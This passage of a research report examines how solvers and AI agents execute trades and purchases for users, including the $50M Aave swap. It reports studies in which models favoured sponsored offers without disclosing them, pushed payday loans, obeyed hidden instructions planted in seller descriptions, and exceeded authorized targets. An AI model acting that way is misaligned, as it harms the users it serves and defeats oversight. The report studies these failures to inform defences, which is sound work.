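| 1inch Fusion | 0.05% to 0.1% better | Usually worse below 1 ETH | Top three have 80% |
| UniswapX | 0% to 0.1% better | Level or worse below 5 ETH | Top two have over 90% |

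The service with the least concentrated solvers had the best results, as the auction model predicts. But three services are too few to establish a cause, and they also differ in their rules and in the orders they attract. The benchmark favors solvers, because a user could have split the order across several pools without a solver, using ordinary routing software.

An earlier price-improvement study by Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024) compared 1inch Fusion and UniswapX with a tougher alternative. According to Yuminaga and colleagues, it simulated each trade with Uniswap's own router and broke the price difference down into its causes. But it ran the simulation at the end of the block, after the real order had gone through. If the solver had just used the same pools, the simulated trade would get worse prices there, making the solver's price look better by comparison. Yuminaga and colleagues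 avoided this by using prices from the start of the block.

### What happened when CoW changed its rewards

Solvers on CoW also earn rewards from the protocol. Until December 2025, the protocol capped the reward per auction at a fixed amount. The CIP-74 reform replaced this with a cap proportional to the revenue CoW earns from the winning proposal, and introduced a fee of about 0.02% of the amount traded. The fee is 20 cents on a $1,000 order and $100 on a $500,000 order, so large orders became much more attractive to win. This favours solvers with large stocks of tokens, which can fill such orders without draining a pool.

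In *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect over 395 days using the sum of the squared market shares, a standard index of concentration that is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five equal firms. The index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, equivalent to a fall from about six equal solvers to about four. The largest solver's share of volume rose from 30% to 40%.

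Most of that increase came from one solver, Rizzolver. Without it, the jump at the reform almost disappears. The pattern across order sizes is sturdier:

| Order size | Change in concentration | Change without Rizzolver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Zhang reports a 4.2% probability of this ordering arising by chance, which is the lowest possible value because four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways. UniswapX, which had not changed its rules, also became more concentrated that month, but 23 days later and because of a different firm.

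The shift doesn't seem to have cost users money on average. Zhang found no change in execution quality across 333,264 trades, and would probably have detected an average change of 0.07%, or $70 on a $100,000 order. That average could still hide a loss confined to the largest orders.

### The swap of 12 March 2026

On 12 March 2026, a user of Aave, a lending service on Ethereum, tried to convert a deposit of 50.4 million USDT (a dollar token) into AAVE, the service's own token. The deposit would have bought about 450,000 AAVE at market prices, but the user received 327, worth about $36,000.

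Aave's app had sent the order to CoW Protocol, and both organizations published post-mortems two days later. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) sets out what they agree and disagree on.

Three solvers answered the request for a quote. The best quotes would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, a loss of about 90%. But CoW's software rejected any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas, a limit left over from older code. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE. Aave's app used that as the price and subtracted a tolerance of 1.21%, which made the signed minimum 324.95 AAVE. The app also warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user ticked a box on a phone to accept it.

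The outdated limit may have mattered less than it seems. According to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*, the best route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in a single transaction, so it would have failed even without that limit. It is unclear whether any of the other rejected routes would have worked.

CoW then held three auctions for the order. A solver called Solver E in CoW's post-mortem won the first two with a much better route but never submitted a transaction, and then stopped bidding. Solver B, whose bids had been getting worse from one auction to the next, won the third by default. CoW's system could not detect that a winner kept failing to deliver. In March, CoW was still investigating why Solver E had failed. Its route may also have needed too much gas, but this is a guess.

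| Stage | AAVE | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | 450,000 | $50.4 million |
| Best quotes, rejected | About 50,000 | $5–6 million |
| Quote that passed | 329 | $36,200 |
| Signed minimum | 324.95 | $35,700 |
| Received | 327.24 | $36,000 |

The quote therefore already included nearly the whole loss. The user received about two AAVE less than the quote and 0.7% more than the signed minimum. Execution may have cost the user millions compared with Solver E's route, but only if that route could have worked.

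### Where the money went

Ehsan1579 (2026), in *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, traced the transaction. Solver B's route first exchanged the USDT for 17,958 WETH in a large Uniswap pool. It then put all of that WETH into a pool on another exchange, SushiSwap, that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. The order was about a thousand times the pool's WETH and bought 99.9% of its AAVE.

The first exchange was also a bad trade, although Ehsan1579 calls it normal. The user paid about $2,808 per ETH, whereas ETH had traded at $2,083.54 on Binance at one point the day before, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*. Coin Metrics values the 17,958 WETH at $38.2 million in *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome*, so the order lost roughly $12 million in the large pool and $38 million in the small one.

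A bot then sold 128.57 AAVE into the small pool and received 17,930 WETH. The evidence supports Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, which calls this a back-run. The user's trade was the first in that pool in the block, and the bot's transaction came directly after it. Coin Metrics describes the bot's trade as a sandwich attack, as do reports cited by The Block, but Coin Metrics' own account has the bot buying and selling within a single transaction. Ethereum runs each transaction without interruption, so the user's trade can't have taken place between the bot's purchase and its sale.

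The pool's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If the pool keeps the product of its holdings constant and charges a 0.3% fee, its holdings at the end of the previous block imply that the user's order should have bought 331.305 AAVE, which is the amount it did buy. If an attacker had bought AAVE from the pool first, the order would have bought less.

The bot kept 4,824 ETH, worth about $10 million, and paid 13,088 ETH, about $28 million, to Titan, the company that built the block. Other bots also profited. DL News puts the total at $35 million or more for Titan and about $13 million for the bots. According to the head of a rival solver, the solver that executed the order earned a fee of about $340. It may also have received part of a $452 surplus.

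This is a poor example of extraction by the solver, which gained almost nothing. The money went to bots and a block builder that had made no promise to the user. CoW suspects that the order leaked from a private channel, because Etherscan, which displays Ethereum's records, labelled it as publicly visible before it went into the block. A leak could have helped the bots prepare, but it didn't worsen the user's price. The user would have needed an arrangement that returns part of the profit from back-runs to get some of the money back.

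### Aave's account and CoW's account

Aave blamed the illiquid market. According to yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, Aave distinguished slippage, a change from the quoted price, from price impact, which was already in the quote. Aave is right about this distinction. The slippage limit worked, and an internal record shows that the user accepted the warning.

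But an illiquid market doesn't explain why the app let the order through. Rekt quotes Marc Zeller, a critic of Aave's management, as saying that the previous version of the app had a hard limit of about 30%. Aave has since blocked swaps with a price impact above 25%, though users can switch the block off. Ehsan1579 also found that the app had requested its quote without details of some of the order's steps, so the quoted trade differed slightly from the one the user signed. In a later article, listed in *The MEV Letter*, Ehsan argued that the app had shown the user an optimistic quote, but that is hard to reconcile with the warning in Aave's records.

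CoW was more self-critical in its account and removed the outdated gas limit. It also pointed out that even the best quotes meant losing about 90%, which is true of a single all-or-nothing order for the full amount. Coin Metrics argues that an order of this size should be split up and executed over time in several markets.

Large orders on CoW can trade very close to the market price when the tokens are easy to trade. *Independent look at ENS Endowment execution quality* covers about $39 million of orders of at least $250,000 each, placed by the treasury of ENS, a service that assigns names to Ethereum addresses. On widely traded pairs, the treasury lost about 0.005% relative to the market price, or roughly $2,000 in total.

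### When an AI agent passes the job on

No AI agent is known to have been involved in the March swap, but an agent that trades through solvers would rely on the same chain of executors. Xia and colleagues propose a condition for faithful execution that concerns only the final state of the blockchain, so it doesn't cover how thoroughly a solver searched. If one solver checks every market and another checks only one, but both deliver the same 327 AAVE, any condition based only on the final state will give the same result for both.

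Each check in the March swap also relied on the step before it. Aave's app derived the signed minimum from the quote. CoW's software compared the order with the quote, and according to Ehsan1579 it accepted a quote as reasonable if the output and the gas fee were both above zero. The settlement contract compared the result with the signed minimum. All the signatures and contracts were valid, but none of them required anyone to look for a better price. Only the warning was based on a comparison with the market, and the user only had to tick a box in response. An AI agent with permission to complete purchases might tick such a box as a routine step.

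The same thing could happen with the laptop. Suppose the user's agent hires a buying service, which quotes $1,150. The agent authorizes up to $1,160, and the service buys the laptop for $1,148. The service can report that it spent $12 less than its limit, and the agent can report that it stayed under the user's cap of $1,200. Neither has to mention the shop that charges $1,000, and possibly neither knows about it. If a better supplier had accepted the order twice and failed to deliver, the agent might not find out.

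An agent can partly protect itself by taking its minimum from a source that none of the executors control. In March, a published price for AAVE would have been enough. A minimum set at even half the market value of the user's money would have been about 225,000 AAVE. Solver B could not have filled that order, and the user would still have had $50.4 million in USDT. Setting a minimum is harder for purchases without a published price, such as a used laptop or a week of someone's work, because the agent may have no way to judge a quote except by asking for more quotes.

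## How AI agents choose among permitted offers

Asking for more quotes helps only if the agent compares them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents do this in a simulated market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses.

### Taking the first offer

Each customer's agent received a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The researchers scored each purchase as

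utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and value is twice the average price of the requested items. For items that cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 scores $22. A $15 order from a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −$15.

When the directory returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. But every model favoured whichever proposal arrived first. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first.

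These figures show which proposal won but don't measure how much the customer lost. The customer loses nothing if the first offer is as good as the others. Suppose three shops each offer the laptop at a price equally likely to be anywhere from $1,000 to $1,200, and they reply in random order. An agent that takes the first offer pays $1,100 on average, while one that takes the cheapest of the three pays $1,050. The loss would grow if shops learned that agents reward speed more than price, because the fastest shop could then charge close to the cap.

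Another experiment suggests that the habit does cost customers money. When the directory returned 100 results instead of three, total customer utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted poor proposals that arrived early. They also suggest that the extra text may have confused some models. These models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

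### Position, labels and small price differences

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) copied Amazon listings into a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked an agent to pick one for a typical person.

Some tests had one right answer. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 missed it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes.

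The main experiment used 500 random arrangements for each of eight product categories, with varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (sum of exp(U) over all eight products)

Here U_j is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price, rating, reviews and own appeal. All three models tested favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, if it chose it 4.5% of the time in that corner.

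The fitted effects can be compared with a difference in price. Suppose two desk lamps cost $20 and $23 and the agent finds them equally attractive otherwise. If it buys one of the two, the chance that it picks the $23 lamp is:

| Model | Both lamps in the same row | $23 lamp in the top row, $20 lamp below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 51% |

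The percentages for the same row would be too high for two identical lamps, because the fitted model allows for unrecorded differences between products. The increase from moving the more expensive lamp to the top row is the effect of position.

Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to 8% or 9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%. The marketplace decides who gets the "Overall Pick" label, and a seller who has it could charge 65% to 138% more without losing sales.

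Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but some position bias remained. The biases also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its position bias from the bottom row to the top.

Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of search results had almost no effect on which business GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. Their test used three identical businesses, and the agents could talk to them before choosing. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

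### Sellers that write for the agent

Sellers can adapt once they know how agents choose. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

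Such a rewrite can be honest, since a clearer description can help an agent choose well. But the product and its price had not changed, so any agent that switched to the product was responding to the wording.

Bansal and colleagues tested how agents respond to dishonest businesses, which claimed fake awards, invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. A mandate that lists the item and a maximum price would have allowed those payments if the business sold the item at or below that price.

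### Operators with something to sell

A seller has to influence the agent from outside, but the company that operates the agent can write its instructions. Advertising gives that company a reason to favour some sellers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should not influence ordinary answers.

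In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an operator wants them to favour certain offers. They told 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant whose owner had deals with certain airlines, chosen at random for each trial. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

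Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In other tests, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in roughly nine out of ten trials. The models also tended not to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, even though Claude had been among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight.

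Of these experiments, this one most closely matches the laptop agent that takes a $60 commission. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350, the other costs $600, and the booking company earns a 10% commission on sponsored flights only. A user who follows the advice to book the sponsored flight loses $750. The company gains $135, which is the extraction, and the airline keeps the other $615. An agent that weighs both sides' money would have reason to recommend the sponsored flight only if it valued the user's dollar at less than 18 cents of the company's.

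The models in these tests only gave advice, and the user could still refuse. An agent with a standing mandate could buy the expensive ticket without asking the user if the price was under the cap. Models may behave the same way when they spend the money themselves, but this is an inference.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) replicated the original study with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%. Two of the newest models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, had the highest rates. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, compared with about 71% in the original study, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

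Measurements of this kind are fragile. Maier and colleagues first got a rate of 4.7%, although the original results implied about 65%. The model that graded the answers had used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict.

They also found that when users first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to 0% for the OpenAI models. This simple defence helps a user who is present and knows to ask. It may not help someone who has delegated the whole purchase, because the operator's software may control which instructions reach the model.

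When the operator was promoting payday lenders, models recommended these expensive short-term loans even to users who described financial distress. Both OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison tables to solve this more serious problem.

The operator's instructions seem to cause this behaviour. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how chatbots described sponsored and ordinary books. The descriptions were practically indistinguishable unless the models were instructed to persuade. When they were, they used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books, and added warnings and caveats to descriptions of the others. The models rarely made outright false claims.

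Restricting advertising might not leave users better off. In the economic model from *Monetizing Intelligence*, a tighter limit on ads makes the service less annoying but also leaves less money to improve it.

### Who gains from a poor choice

An expensive purchase can result from a bias that nobody intended, from a seller's manipulation or from the operator's commercial interest.

| Cause | Who gains | Is it extraction? |
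| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended bias | Whichever seller replied first or was at the top of the page | No, unless that seller is connected to the executor |
| Manipulation by a seller | The manipulating seller | No, unless it shares the gain with the executor |
| Operator's commercial interest | The operator and its sponsors | Yes, up to the operator's extra gain |

Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. But a company that runs a marketplace and notices that agents prefer the top row can profit by charging sellers more for it. If the company also runs the agent, the extra fees it earns from its users' overpayments are extraction, even if nobody designed the bias. Sponsors may also pay someone other than the operator. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies advertising delivered by tool servers, which give agents access to outside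 services.

An auditor could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so a preference for sponsored flights could not be due to the airlines' reputations. Shuffling the order of offers would similarly reveal a position bias, but a user making a single purchase can't run either test.

### Generative extractable value

MEV measures what a party can gain by choosing and ordering transactions. When language models make the decisions, a party can also gain by controlling what the models read. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, extend MEV to include this and call the result generative extractable value (GEV):

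GEV = sup over σ in Σ_ctx of V(σ) − sup over σ in Σ_0 of V(σ)

V(σ) is the average value that one party captures with strategy σ, and "sup" is the highest value that a set of strategies can reach or approach. Σ_0 contains only honest strategies, in which the party follows its role and sends only relevant facts. Σ_ctx also includes strategies in which the party can control the order of transactions, the messages that other parties' models see, and the context those models work from, such as the documents they retrieve.

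GEV is therefore the difference between the most a party could earn with all this control and the most it could earn honestly. It can be split by adding one form of control at a time, as in this invented example:

| What the party controls | Most it can earn | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond its honest role | $100 | – |
| Order of transactions | $110 | $10 |
| Order and messages | $125 | $15 |
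| Order, messages and context | $140 | $15 |

The GEV here is $40. The first $10 corresponds to the gain from ordering that MEV research studies.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the gain from messages with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two agents value an item at $100 and $90 and would normally bid those amounts. The seller's description persuades each to bid $5 more. The same agent wins but pays $95 instead of $90, so GEV is at least $5. The seller did not need to know either agent's valuation, and the auction followed its rules.

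If the valuations were $100 and $98, the winner would pay $103 for something worth $100 to its user. Messages tailored to each bidder could also give the item to the bidder who values it less. If the agents value it at $100 and $91, lowering the first bid by $5 and raising the second by $5 makes the second agent win, which wastes $9 of value. When messages can shift each bid by at most $5, the waste can approach but never exceed $10.

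Signatures don't prevent this, because they protect the terms only after the agent has decided on them. Sun and colleagues show that the messages would have no effect if each agent based its bid only on a valuation fixed in advance and a standard set of facts. Someone would still have to choose those facts.

Sun and colleagues derive limits on GEV but do not measure it, and they assume the size of the shift in bids. Other experiments measure parts of the effect in different units. Allouah and colleagues measured how a seller's wording changes market share. *The Illusion of Choice* combined false sources with instructions to present the evidence misleadingly, which reduced decision accuracy by up to 28 percentage points for AI agents and up to 50 for humans. To estimate GEV, researchers would also need to know how much money the manipulating party made and how much it would have made by stating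 only the facts.

GEV differs from extraction because, like MEV, it counts one party's gain regardless of who bears the loss. In the auction, the seller receives the money, not whoever runs the losing or winning agent. The definition also covers only control over other parties' models, so it excludes an operator that instructs its own agent to favour sponsors, although the effect on the user is similar.

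### Bargaining on the user's behalf

When a price is negotiable, the user's cap is valuable information to the seller. Suppose a seller would accept $950 for the laptop and the user's cap is $1,200. The signature permits any price in between. If the two agents split the difference, the user pays $1,075. A seller that knows the cap and has no competition could hold out for nearly $1,200.

AP2 puts the price range in the payment mandate, so a merchant that receives only the checkout mandate doesn't need to see it. The agent can still reveal the maximum in conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one agent looking for a bicycle opened by saying it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. The disclosure may not have mattered, because everyone in the experiment had the same $100 budget. A single exchange also doesn't show how often agents do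 this. Anthropic warns that people might also learn to trick agents into revealing information.

Project Deal was a week-long market for the belongings of 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated with one another without further human approval. In the version with real trades, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

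Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. To estimate the difference in bargaining skill, the researchers compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two versions. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user 12% to 13% of the average price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

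The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They saw the results of all four versions before learning which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

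The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so they may have cared less about price than ordinary customers would. Their rankings also depended on which items they ended up with. Still, the models were assigned at random, which makes the price gap stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own models.

Users could not make up for a weaker model by asking it to bargain harder. Sellers who requested aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who requested aggressive tactics did not pay significantly less.

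If a user knowingly chooses a cheap agent and gets a bad bargain, the operator extracts nothing, because the money goes to the other side. The operator does extract something if it secretly uses a weak model when the user has paid for a strong one. Suppose the switch saves the operator 10 cents and makes the user pay the seller $2.45 more. The operator extracts only the 10 cents, which the user paid towards a better model. It would gain little from each purchase, but the user could lose over 20 times as much and would probably not notice.

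### Permitted work done badly

An agent can also do worse work than it is capable of. Limits on tool calls wouldn't reliably prevent this, because doing less rarely requires a forbidden call.

Tests of whether agents stay within their limits don't measure how much effort they put into permitted work or how well they do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks that tempted them to go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

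An agent's effort is difficult to specify in a mandate. A user could require a shopping agent to contact at least ten sellers and use a log to verify that it did. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many the directory returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

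Another option is to have a second model judge the work before the user pays. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models the same 120 answers to users' requests. Human raters had scored 72 of the answers below a chosen standard. Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 of those 72 and rejected 25 of the 48 good ones. The smaller Qwen3.5 2B approved 57 of the poor answers and all but four of the good ones.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Among eight smaller models, the typical majority vote approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers, whether the committee had one member or seven. Five of the eight approved more than half of the poor answers individually, so a majority often did too. Judges that make the same mistakes also add less than their number suggests. According to a formula Sun and colleagues use, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

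n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth only 2.5.

The researchers then fed the verdicts to an escrow contract, which held each payment until a judge approved the work or the deadline passed. The contract carried out the verdict in all 3,840 settlements, including when it paid for a poor answer.

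## Choosing what the user signs, and combining separate approvals

A user can keep the final decision by approving every action personally. But the executor still writes the proposals, and it can combine approvals that the user gave separately.

### Proposals the user can only accept or refuse

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it. The official, whom they call the agenda setter, makes one proposal. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect, which may be last year's budget or zero.

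The model also works for one user and one AI agent. Suppose a user wants lunch for an office meeting, would ideally spend $100, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The agent's operator earns 10% of the bill. If the user refuses the agent's proposal, there is no lunch. When the agent proposes a $199 lunch, the user approves, because spending $99 too much is slightly better than spending $100 too little. The operator earns $19.90 instead of the $10 it would earn from a $100 lunch.

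If the user's ideal is v and the fallback q is below it, the most the user will approve is

2v − q

With a fallback of $0, that is $200. If the user could easily order $60 worth of sandwiches instead, it would be $140. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a worse fallback gives the setter more power. They warned that "zero-base" budget reviews, which make an agency justify its whole budget from nothing, could therefore raise spending on programs that nobody wants to lose.

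The result assumes that the setter knows what the voters want, nobody else can make a proposal, there is a single vote, and the setter can't change the fallback. An AI agent might be able to change the fallback, though. For example, if it waits until 11:45 to ask about lunch, the sandwich shop may no longer be an option. This is an inference from the model, and researchers haven't measured it.

School budgets in Oregon provided a real-world test of the model. State law based each district's fallback on its spending in 1916, which in many districts was too little to keep the schools open. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts and found support for the model. Voters also seemed unaware of much of the state aid their schools received, which made the fallback look worse than it was and led to higher spending. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed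 districts at least the previous year's budget. According to *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal), this sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters with the fallback.

The Oregon officials could also hold another vote after losing one. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote in 1971, and all 42 passed a budget by the fourth. In theory, a setter with several attempts should start with a high proposal and then lower it. A user who expects this can wait for a better offer, but will have to deal with more requests. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) adds that each refusal gives the proposer information about what the other side wants, although Ladha and colleagues found no sign that the school officials learned from their defeats.

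### Letting the user see alternatives

The agent loses this power if the user can reply "make it $100" and the agent has to comply. A second agent with a competing proposal would also help the user. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would remove their advantage or only reduce it.

A proposer that doesn't know the user's ideal may offer a menu of alternatives. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden worked out when a menu is the proposer's best strategy in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020). Suppose the user's ideal lunch budget could be anything from $0 to $200, office rules forbid spending more than $200, and the operator wants to maximize average spending. The figures below assume that the probability of each ideal budget rises or falls in a straight line across that range.

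| Which budgets are more likely | Best single offer | Average spending with that offer | Average spending if the user picks any amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small ones | $133 | $59 | $67 |
| Large ones | $200 | $150 | $133 |

When small budgets are more likely, users would refuse the $133 offer 56% of the time, so the operator earns more by letting them choose, and they get exactly the lunch they want. When large budgets are more likely, the operator earns more with a single $200 offer. An agent that has read the user's messages and past orders may already know what the user wants and not need a menu. In a similar model, *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that an approver does worst when the proposer knows exactly what the approver wants.

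The agent usually also writes the description the user relies on. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) use a model to show that when the two sides' interests differ enough, a proposer with some control over what the approver learns can push its proposals further by revealing only part of the information.

### When the user can't judge the proposal

The user in the lunch example knows what $199 buys. Often, though, the user can't tell whether a proposal is any good and can only wonder why the agent chose it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies this situation. In its main example, each option is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, and x is 1 on average, so a random option would usually benefit both.

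The proposer doesn't pick at random, however. If the approver can never evaluate proposals, the proposer picks the option with the highest x. With K options to choose from, this averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For three options the sum is 1.83, which leaves the approver slightly better off than refusing. For four it is 2.08, so the approver should refuse everything, and both sides end up worse off than when the agent has only three to choose from.

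The result is less extreme if the approver can sometimes evaluate the proposal. With eight options and a one-in-four chance of this, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time. But an approver who can't evaluate it should still accept only about 17% of the time, and only 34% of proposals go through overall. Both sides would do better if somebody picked an option at random.

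A menu doesn't always solve this problem. If the approver can never evaluate the options, accepting is worthwhile with up to three options available, or up to six if the proposer must offer two of them. But with eight options and a one-in-four chance that the approver can evaluate them, a menu of two lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. A dishonest agent can also fill a short list with its favourites. Still, the approver was better off with the menu in every case Ali and colleagues show.

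### How people approve in practice

Users of AI agents seem to accept many bad proposals, unlike the rational approver in this theory, who refuses many good ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The 97% is hard to interpret because most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

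In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check the default.

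Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loss of attention as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. A tool that widens an agent's permissions because the user has always said yes could therefore be treating habit, tiredness or deadline pressure as trust.

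Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

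People outside the software industry also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated agent for a day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assignment. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. The rate was 35% for reading private messages and 88% for calling the airport about a flight. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

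Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about the extra actions, they approved 67%. Overall, this group's block rate for the extra actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting participants later and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison slightly.

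Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a language model, which gave them little visibility or control.

### Approving something other than what the user sees

A careful user still depends on an accurate description of the action. In a study with eight participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the most common agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. These were mistakes, but an attacker can create the same mismatch deliberately.

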